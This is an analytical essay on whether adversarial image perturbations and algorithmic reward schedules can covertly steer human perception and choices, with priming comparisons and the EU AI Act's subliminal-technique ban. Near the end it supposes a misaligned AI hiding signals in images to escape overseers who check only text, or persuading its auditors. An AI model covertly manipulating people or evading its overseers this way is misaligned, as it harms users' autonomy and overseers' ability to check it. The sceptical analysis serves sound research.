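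In *The perspectival shift*, Stafford (2014) calls the definition of unconscious processing that Bargh promoted incoherent. He also objects that researchers discover an influence by comparing group averages, then attribute it to the reasoning of individual participants. This objection matters when effects are weak. At an ε of 2, people followed the perturbation on 52 percent of trials. If it never pushed anyone the other way, it changed about two choices in every hundred, and a participant who denied that it had affected a particular choice would be right about 98 percent of the time. Failure to report such a rare influence would be little evidence of a special unconscious process.

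It is also unclear what participants would have been unaware of. The researchers asked them to judge the pictures, so they knew their answers depended on how the pictures looked. Someone who chose one omelette because it seemed slightly furry would know what had influenced them, even without knowing that a network had added the fur. Neither team asked participants what they thought had influenced them.

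### Do people notice the changes?

Machine-learning researchers often describe adversarial changes as imperceptible. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) argues that this is often wrong, because pictures that reliably fool robust networks tend to contain visible flaws. Its method is meant to make the changes harder to see by confining them to the busier parts of a picture.

The largest test of such claims used a different kind of adversarial image. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) studied six "unrestricted" methods, which don't limit how much each pixel can change. Three methods alter a picture's colours, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. The researchers had 346 people each rate 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They then used equivalence tests to check whether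 the average ratings of real and altered pictures differed by less than 0.2 points.

All six methods failed to make their changes invisible. Even for the least noticeable method, the real photographs scored 1.1 points higher on average. That method fooled the network on only 8 percent of photographs, while the most noticeable one fooled it on 92 percent. The network was robust, so the methods may have had to make larger changes than usual. The study therefore provides little evidence about perturbations with an ε of 2, but it is a good reason to test claims of invisibility before accepting them.

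The ratings of real photographs also varied, averaging between 0.9 and 1.0 in four of the experiments but only 0.6 in the experiment with the least noticeable method. People apparently became more suspicious of every picture when the altered ones were hard to spot. A researcher who counted only the altered pictures people caught would mistake this suspicion for an ability to see the changes.

The same problem affects *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, in which people flagged 42 percent of the altered pictures at an ε of 16. If they had also flagged 42 percent of the unaltered ones, their sensitivity would have been zero. In its second test, participants had to pick 20 of 40 pictures, all of them altered, so the detection rates for the four methods had to average about 50 percent whatever people saw. The test could show which method was most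 noticeable, but not how noticeable any of them was.

Other tests of small perturbations give a rough idea of what people can detect:

- *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) used 30 pairs of original and altered face photographs for each size of perturbation. Volunteers trying to identify the altered picture performed at chance with an ε of 4 and were right 60.8 percent of the time with an ε of 8.
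- Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people almost always missed the smallest changes but detected those with an ε of 4.8 fairly often.
- In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), people judged whether single faces had been altered. They were right about 47 percent of the pictures at an ε of 10 and 68 percent at an ε of 25. Each judgement was the majority vote of 11 people, which can make weak individual sensitivity look stronger. People could also answer that they couldn't tell, which may explain why the lower figure is below 50 percent.

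The pictures and tasks differ, so these results don't establish a single threshold. A score at chance in a small study also doesn't rule out weak sensitivity. If each volunteer judged 30 pairs, a study would need more than 160 volunteers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an accuracy of 52 percent, which is as large as the bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found at an ε of 2.

The closest thing to a subliminal adversarial effect comes from *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022). The researchers designed perturbations to change the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, then tested separately whether people could see them. Fifty people saw two pictures for 100 ms each, a tenth of a second apart, and judged whether they were identical. When the perturbations had an ℓ2 budget of 1, people were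 right 51 percent of the time. On the same scale, an ε of 32 corresponds to 48.7, so the smallest perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues used, with an ε of 2, correspond to about 3. The nearly undetectable perturbations were about a third of that size, yet they changed the monkeys' neural activity more than random noise did.

This is not yet evidence of unconscious influence. The researchers compared neural responses in monkeys with judgements made by people, and they didn't test whether the perturbations affected anyone's choices. The comparison also has the weakness that Meyen and colleagues found in priming research. Averaging many neural responses can reveal a change that is barely detectable in a single response, whereas people had to judge each pair as they saw it.

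Veerabadran and colleagues found no convincing evidence that more conspicuous perturbations had more influence when they measured conspicuousness with an automatic index of image similarity. This is one clue that people did not guess the intended category from changes they could see. However, the influence grew with ε, and Fazlija and colleagues found that automatic measures of picture quality often disagree with human judgement.

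### What a direct measure would have to ask

Noticing that a picture has been altered is different from recognizing what the alteration stands for. In a good direct test for masked priming, researchers ask viewers about the feature that could cause the effect. For a perturbation, that feature is the target class, so researchers should test whether viewers can name it. Fazlija and colleagues asked only whether pictures looked modified. Their three colour-based methods had no target class to name, because they were designed to cause any misclassification rather than a particular one.

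Participants in the paired experiments answered nearly this question. Unlike the number task, comparing two omelettes involves no separate target. The two pictures differ only in their perturbations, so "Which looks more like a cat?" is nearly the same question as "Which was perturbed towards 'cat'?" The score of 52 percent could therefore count as the result of a direct test. By the strict standard that sceptics apply to masked primes, it suggests that people could identify the target class slightly better than chance, so it can't also show that they were unaware of that class.

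A proper experiment would use the same pictures in two tasks. In the direct task, the experimenter would explain that a computer had altered each photograph towards a target category, either "cat" or "truck", train people with examples and feedback, and have them name the target. In the indirect task, people would decide as quickly as possible whether each photograph showed an animal. If a photograph of an omelette had been altered towards "cat", people should take longer to answer "no". If people's response times revealed the target more accurately than their direct answers did, the perturbation would have influenced them in a way they couldn't report.

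The experimenter would also need to include unaltered pictures and ask people whether they noticed a change and what they thought affected their answers. The timing of these questions also matters. *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness* (Wentura, Rohr and Kiefer, 2025) discusses a study that asked people to rate their awareness after each trial and found no priming when they reported not seeing the prime. The paper reports four experiments comparing this method with the traditional one, in which a separate direct test follows the priming task. An experiment with adversarial images could assign some participants to each method.

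Such a test would have to be large. If everyone is equally sensitive, researchers need about 4,900 answers in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an accuracy of 52 percent. Showing that people are within two percentage points of chance takes about 5,400 answers if they are guessing. These figures are for pairs, and single pictures would require about twice as many. Online experiments can reach this size. If Veerabadran and colleagues used their four values of ε equally often, they collected more than 9,000 answers for each value in each paired experiment.

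### Effects on a common scale

The sensitivity d′ makes it possible to compare these effects with masked priming. When people choose between two pictures, the formula is

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2), so d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(accuracy).

The √2 is there because the person compares two uncertain impressions. If each impression varies with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them varies with a standard deviation of √2. For the smallest perturbations, the results are

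people: d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.52) = 0.07

network: d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.853) = 1.48.

The network was therefore about 20 times as sensitive as people. On average across all four values of ε, people in the same experiment followed the perturbations on 55 to 57 percent of trials, which gives a d′ of 0.18 to 0.25. When Meyen and colleagues repeated the number experiment, the response times gave a d′ of 0.25. By this measure, the perturbations influenced people about as much as a masked number did, or slightly less.

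A similar calculation works for the larger perturbations that people viewed without a time limit. They chose the wrong animal on 13.5 percent of pictures with upright perturbations and 8.9 percent with flipped ones. The shift towards the wrong answer is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.135) − Φ⁻¹(0.089) = 0.24.

Some of this shift may come from damage to the picture. The shift is also the difference between a push in one direction and a neutral control, whereas the number task compares pushes in opposite directions. The common scale makes the results easier to compare, but these differences remain.

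Cohen's d, the effect size that many of these studies report, can't be used for this comparison. It divides the average effect by how much the scores vary between people, and that variation depends on the number of trials. Suppose that everyone follows the perturbation 52 percent of the time in the long run. Over 24 trials, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so

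d = 2 / 10.2 = 0.20.

This is close to the 0.18 that Veerabadran and colleagues found, which suggests that most of the variation between their participants was due to chance. If each participant did 485 trials, the average number in masked priming experiments with categorization tasks, the standard deviation would fall to 2.3 points and d would rise to 0.88. That is larger than the average d of 0.80 for masked priming in those tasks, even though the perturbation would have no more influence than before. Real differences between people would make d smaller, but it would still depend on the number of trials. So d can be large just because researchers measured a tiny effect precisely.

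### What carries over from priming research

Forced choices make small biases easier to see in both kinds of experiment. A shift of 0.07 standard deviations changes about three answers in a hundred when a person is equally likely to give either answer. If the person would otherwise be right 99.4 percent of the time, the same shift changes only about one answer in 750. This explains why a perturbation can affect the choice between two omelettes but hardly ever makes someone mistake an omelette for a cat, and why primes had the most influence in the gambling game when neither option was clearly better.

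The influence of a masked word has to last until the target appears, and most of it is gone after about a tenth of a second. This limit is less relevant to adversarial images, because the perturbation is part of the picture people are judging and can affect them for as long as they look. The effect may end when they look away, however. Neither adversarial team tested whether a perturbed picture affects later judgements of something else, which is what researchers claimed to show for words in the walking experiment.

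The failed replications of behavioural priming are also a poor guide to whether the adversarial results will hold up. Another laboratory can show the same image files, and online participants never meet an experimenter whose expectations could influence them. Veerabadran and colleagues found that some pictures influenced several separate groups of participants. A network not used to make the perturbations also weakly predicted which pictures would influence people most, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29. Defenders of behavioural priming have rarely been able to predict when an effect would appear. Flexible analysis could still have exaggerated the adversarial effects, so they need independent replication too.

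Because adversarial images are optimized, the size of older effects is also a poor guide to how large future ones could be. A priming researcher who wants a stronger effect can try other words or timings, but a researcher making adversarial images can also repeat the search for a perturbation with a network that responds more like a person. Perturbations from robust networks have influenced people much more than masked primes usually do, though they also changed the pictures far more than the smallest perturbations in the paired experiments.

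## Whether AI systems could influence people covertly through images

Both teams that showed adversarial photographs to people warned about misuse. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues suggested that someone could make a politician's photograph look more or less trustworthy to affect an election. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues expressed concern that networks can produce pictures that alter human perception, and suggested that people might use this in everyday settings to influence choices.

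### The case for concern

Veerabadran and colleagues argue that a weak effect on each person can still be reliable across a population, and that automation could make it easier to reach a very large number of people. Software already selects and resizes many of the pictures people see online, and AI systems generate some of them. A system with this control could prepare a different perturbation for every picture and perhaps every viewer, record what people do next, and use the results to improve its perturbations.

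The technique has also advanced. The 2023 experiments found effects with smaller perturbations and longer exposures than those used in 2018, partly because they asked people a more sensitive question. Researchers have since obtained much larger effects with robust networks.

### The case from the subliminal record

The large claims made for subliminal influence since 1957, from Vicary's about popcorn sales to those for self-help tapes, have held up poorly, and the best-supported effects are small and immediate. A sceptic can reasonably expect the same pattern with adversarial images.

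Priming research is a good guide to how quickly hidden influences fade and how rarely they change decisions, but a poor guide to how strongly an optimized image could affect perception while someone is looking at it. An AI system would have to meet several conditions to influence people covertly on a large scale, and the evidence differs for each.

### A good enough model of the viewer

The smallest perturbations affect people far less than they affect networks, and Veerabadran and colleagues suggest four reasons. Networks learn from less varied material than people do, and usually learn only to classify. They have at best an implicit representation of a scene's three-dimensional structure, and most lack the feedback connections of the visual cortex. In studies the team cites, networks became harder to fool when researchers reduced these differences.

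This complicates the prediction that better models of vision will bring stronger hidden influence. A better search can only find weaknesses that human vision already has. A network that processes images more like a person does should better predict what affects people, but it may also show that there is less to exploit.

The macaque experiments are the best evidence that changes people would hardly notice can have large effects in the brain. But even after researchers fitted the network to each animal, it predicted more control over the neurons than they achieved. To investigate why, Gaziv and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced the monkey's neurons with artificial ones from their own network. This made the general model of vision correct by construction, so they only had to fit it to the particular neurons. Even when they did so with a set of pictures as large as ImageNet, the ratio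 of intended to unintended effects was only a fifth of what the fitted model predicted. Fitting a model to an individual could therefore remain difficult even with a perfect general model of vision.

### Getting the picture to the viewer intact

Some perturbations are too small to save. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the changes in the well-known panda picture are smaller than one step on the scale from 0 to 255, so a standard 8-bit image file can't store them. A perturbation with an ε of 2 can be stored, but websites often shrink and compress uploaded pictures. Common compression methods discard fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss, which could include much of such a small change.

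Elsayed and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial images can still fool networks after someone photographs them. For people, the evidence is indirect. Participants in the 2023 experiments used their own screens at home, so the effect on people doesn't depend on laboratory equipment. Nobody appears to have tested whether it survives social media compression. Changes to edges and shapes, which seem to affect people most, would probably survive it better than very fine patterns.

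### Traits instead of categories

The experiments with people used categories such as cats, snakes and bottles. Both teams used perceived trustworthiness as an example to explain the danger, but neither tested it. Veerabadran and colleagues write that their method might make a politician look more cat-like, but that it is still an open question whether a perturbation can make someone seem more trustworthy.

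Someone trying to covertly change how trustworthy a face looks would need a network that predicts how trustworthy people find it. People disagree about trustworthiness more than about whether something is a cat, so the network would have a vaguer target. But the lack of an obvious right answer might also make the judgement easier to influence, because perturbations had their clearest effects when nothing else in the picture showed what the answer was.

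Researchers could test this by showing people two versions of the same face and asking which looks more trustworthy in some blocks of trials and which looks older in others. This is the same kind of control as the questions about cats and trucks. They would also have to check what the perturbation changed in the face. If it lifts the corners of the mouth, it has made the person smile, which ordinary photo editing can also do, and a campaign that wants a friendlier picture can choose one.

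More speculatively, Gaziv and colleagues suggest that a perturbation might alter activity in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions, while barely changing what a person sees. The visual area they studied connects to both regions, but they did not record from either. They hope for beneficial uses, perhaps delivered through augmented reality glasses.

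### From seeing to choosing

In the experiments with pairs of pictures, people chose the picture that looked more like a cat, so their judgement of the pictures was also their choice. A voter who finds a candidate's face slightly less trustworthy also has the candidate's party, record and opponents to consider. Nobody has shown that an adversarial perturbation can change such a decision.

Research on nudges (changes to how options are presented) gives some idea of how hard this step is. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) summarise the evidence in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Making organ donation the default seemed to increase people's willingness to donate considerably. But a meta-analysis that corrected for publication bias found that the average effect of nudges was only 0.04 standard deviations (95 percent credible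 interval 0.00 to 0.14). Individual nudges may work much better than the average. Still, many nudges are visible when people decide, while a perturbed photograph would usually have to influence a later decision about something else.

Real decisions also tend to have more than two options, including doing nothing. Dujmović and colleagues showed with fooling images that an experimenter can choose options that make a weak influence possible to detect, but someone trying to influence a shopper or voter usually can't control which options that person has.

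### Lasting and going unnoticed

Nobody has tested how long a perturbation's influence lasts, or whether repetition adds to it. A website could show someone altered pictures of the same politician hundreds of times, and this might have more effect than showing one, but the self-help tapes relied on repetition and failed.

Concealment conflicts with the other conditions. A larger perturbation influences people more and should survive compression better, but it is also easier to see. A campaign would have to escape the notice of outsiders as well as viewers. News agencies and photographers keep original files, and a computer can compare two files and find changes too small to see. Pictures generated entirely by an AI system would be harder to check because there is no original.

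### Small effects in large populations

Suppose a million people each make a forced choice between two options, and a perturbation shifts the average by two percentage points, as in the experiment with an ε of 2. The number of choices that change is

1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000.

This assumes that everyone is as undecided as a person comparing two versions of an omelette. If only 5 percent are undecided enough to be moved, the number falls to

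1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1,000.

The other 95 percent might be influenced very slightly. If each would otherwise make their usual choice 99.9 percent of the time, an influence of the same strength would change fewer than 200 additional choices.

Even the figure of 1,000 is too high, because the participants saw two versions side by side. At the sensitivity they showed (d′ = 0.07), seeing only one version would shift an undecided person by about 1.4 percentage points, which reduces the total to about 700. Some files would lose the perturbation before reaching viewers, some people would scroll past the image, and the influence would probably weaken before people chose. If only a tenth of the effect remained by then, about 70 choices would change.

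Veerabadran and colleagues are right that a weak effect can be reliable in a large population. If perturbed images moved 50,000 undecided people by two points, about 1,000 choices would change, far more than the 110 or so by which the total would typically vary by chance. That shift would still be small enough to matter only in a very close election, and an opponent using the same method could cancel it. A shift of 20 points would be much more worrying, so the size of the effect on each person is worth monitoring as perturbations develop.

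### Steering choices with visible events

An algorithm can also influence people by choosing what happens to them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this with events that people could see. They trained one network to predict people's choices in a simple game from records of earlier players, then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer players simulated by the first towards a chosen behaviour. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

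In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if they had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. People still chose the target square, the one the adversary was steering them toward, 70 percent of the time. The adversary usually began by rewarding the target square. Once a person had settled on it, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where the person was unlikely to find them. If the person started choosing the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

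The adversary needed an accurate model of the player. When trained on human data, it steered simulated people to the target 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent when trained on a standard learning algorithm. About three quarters of the bias above 50 percent in simulated people also appeared in real people. For the smallest image perturbations, only about 6 percent of the bias in an unfamiliar network appeared in people. The tasks are very different, but the contrast suggests how much an adversary gains by fitting a model to human behaviour and adapting to each person's responses.

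The two other games gave the adversary different ways to act:

- In a test of self-control, people pressed a key for common shapes and had to hold back for rare ones. The adversary changed only the order of the shapes and did not react to the player. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.
- In an investment game, people decided over ten rounds how much money to entrust to a partner, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. One adversary, playing the partner, built trust with generous repayments and then cut them, earning more than a partner who repaid at random. Another aimed for equal earnings and reduced the gap between the players.

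The participants saw every reward and repayment but did not know that an algorithm had arranged them to influence their choices. The stakes were very low, at one cent per reward in the first game.

The game with the squares has the same rules as a competition that Dan and Loewenstein had launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019) to find out whether mathematical models of choice are better than psychological principles for influencing people. The organisers recruited 3,521 people to play against the entries. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues submitted an algorithm based on the psychological principle that people are attracted to regular patterns. It rewarded the target square in an easily followed sequence and broke off the sequence if the player switched. Players chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, almost exactly what Dezfouli and colleagues had achieved with neural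 networks. Players who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average, and the rest earned 24.6, so following the pattern reduced players' rewards.

Accounts of the competition differ on which method worked best. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their algorithm beat all the others, while *Towards Choice Engineering* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that quantitative models were the most effective. In either case, an algorithm did not need a sophisticated model of the player to be effective.

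Researchers have also studied who is most easily steered. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small networks to people's choices and concluded that the adversary in the game with the squares mainly changed how people reacted to missing a reward. A person's initial pattern of choices predicted how much the adversary changed it, with a correlation of −0.60. Regression to the mean could explain part of this correlation if the researchers calculated the change from the same initial measurement. They propose monitoring for such changes as an early warning.

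### Why hide the influence at all?

An AI system that wants to persuade someone can also just talk to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. In the first two studies, AI moved their ratings by 13.9 points on average, relative to a non-political conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points.

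AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. When people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity, a conversation with AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. These figures aren't on the same scale as a two-point bias in forced choices, but they measure changes in political attitudes and real spending, and no one has produced either change with an adversarial image.

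The influence seems to come from the amount of information. AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to people's sense that the other party had made things up, so a system can mislead people without their noticing, even with sentences they read in full.

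Even these effects faded. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the shift in political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A barely visible change to a photograph is unlikely to have a larger lasting effect than a long conversation full of arguments.

Conversation also has limits as a means of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuader has to reach people and hold their attention, and that their own participants were paid. A picture can be seen in a fraction of a second, even by someone who would refuse to talk, and people can't argue with a pattern they don't recognize as a message. A system might also use images if its overseers checked its text closely but not its pictures. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a system with the wrong goals could persuade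 its auditors, and a hidden signal in an image could in principle serve the same purpose.

These advantages matter only if the hidden signal works. A system that controls which pictures people see already has stronger tools, such as choosing a flattering photograph, writing the caption, or leaving a story out. These don't require a model of the visual cortex, and they are easier to explain away than deliberately altered pixels. For now, a capable system would have little reason to prefer adversarial images, except perhaps when it can't use any more obvious method.

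### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of covert influence. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique's aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so causing them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

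The European Commission published guidelines on the Act's prohibitions in February 2025. They are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. Their examples of subliminal techniques include images flashed too quickly to register consciously and images hidden inside other visual content. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is done openly and with respect for people's ability to decide for themselves.

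An adversarial perturbation with an ε of 2 resembles the example of a hidden image, although it need not contain a recognizable image. One with an ε of 32 is visible, so it is harder to call subliminal, but using it to mislead viewers might still count as a manipulative technique. The other conditions are harder to meet, because a regulator would have to argue that changing about two forced choices out of a hundred "appreciably" impairs people's decisions, and then show that significant harm was likely. The evidence would also be statistical, since an experiment can show that some people in a group chose differently, but not which ones.

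The Act is therefore narrower than the old broadcasting bans, which prohibited the technique whether or not it worked. A company that hid ineffective perturbations in its advertisements could escape the ban even if its aim was forbidden, because significant harm would be unlikely. The Act does consider harm to groups and harm that builds up over time, which could matter if weak effects accumulate.

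Scholars disagree about what "subliminal" should mean here. On a narrow reading, a stimulus is subliminal only if the person cannot perceive it. Critics of the original 2021 proposal, which did not yet mention manipulative or deceptive techniques, objected that this reading would miss most of the ways AI systems might manipulate people. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Nyrup and colleagues, 2023) proposed a broader definition that also covers stimuli people can perceive, if they are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions.

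The broader definition would cover visible perturbations whose meaning nobody recognizes, and probably the reward schedules that Dezfouli and colleagues tested. But people are also often unaware of how ordinary advertising, shop layouts and background music affect them. Under this definition, forbidden techniques would differ from everyday ones mainly in meeting the requirements of distorted behaviour and significant harm. The narrow reading avoids this problem but depends on showing that people did not perceive the stimulus, which psychologists have found hard to establish even for a masked number in a laboratory.
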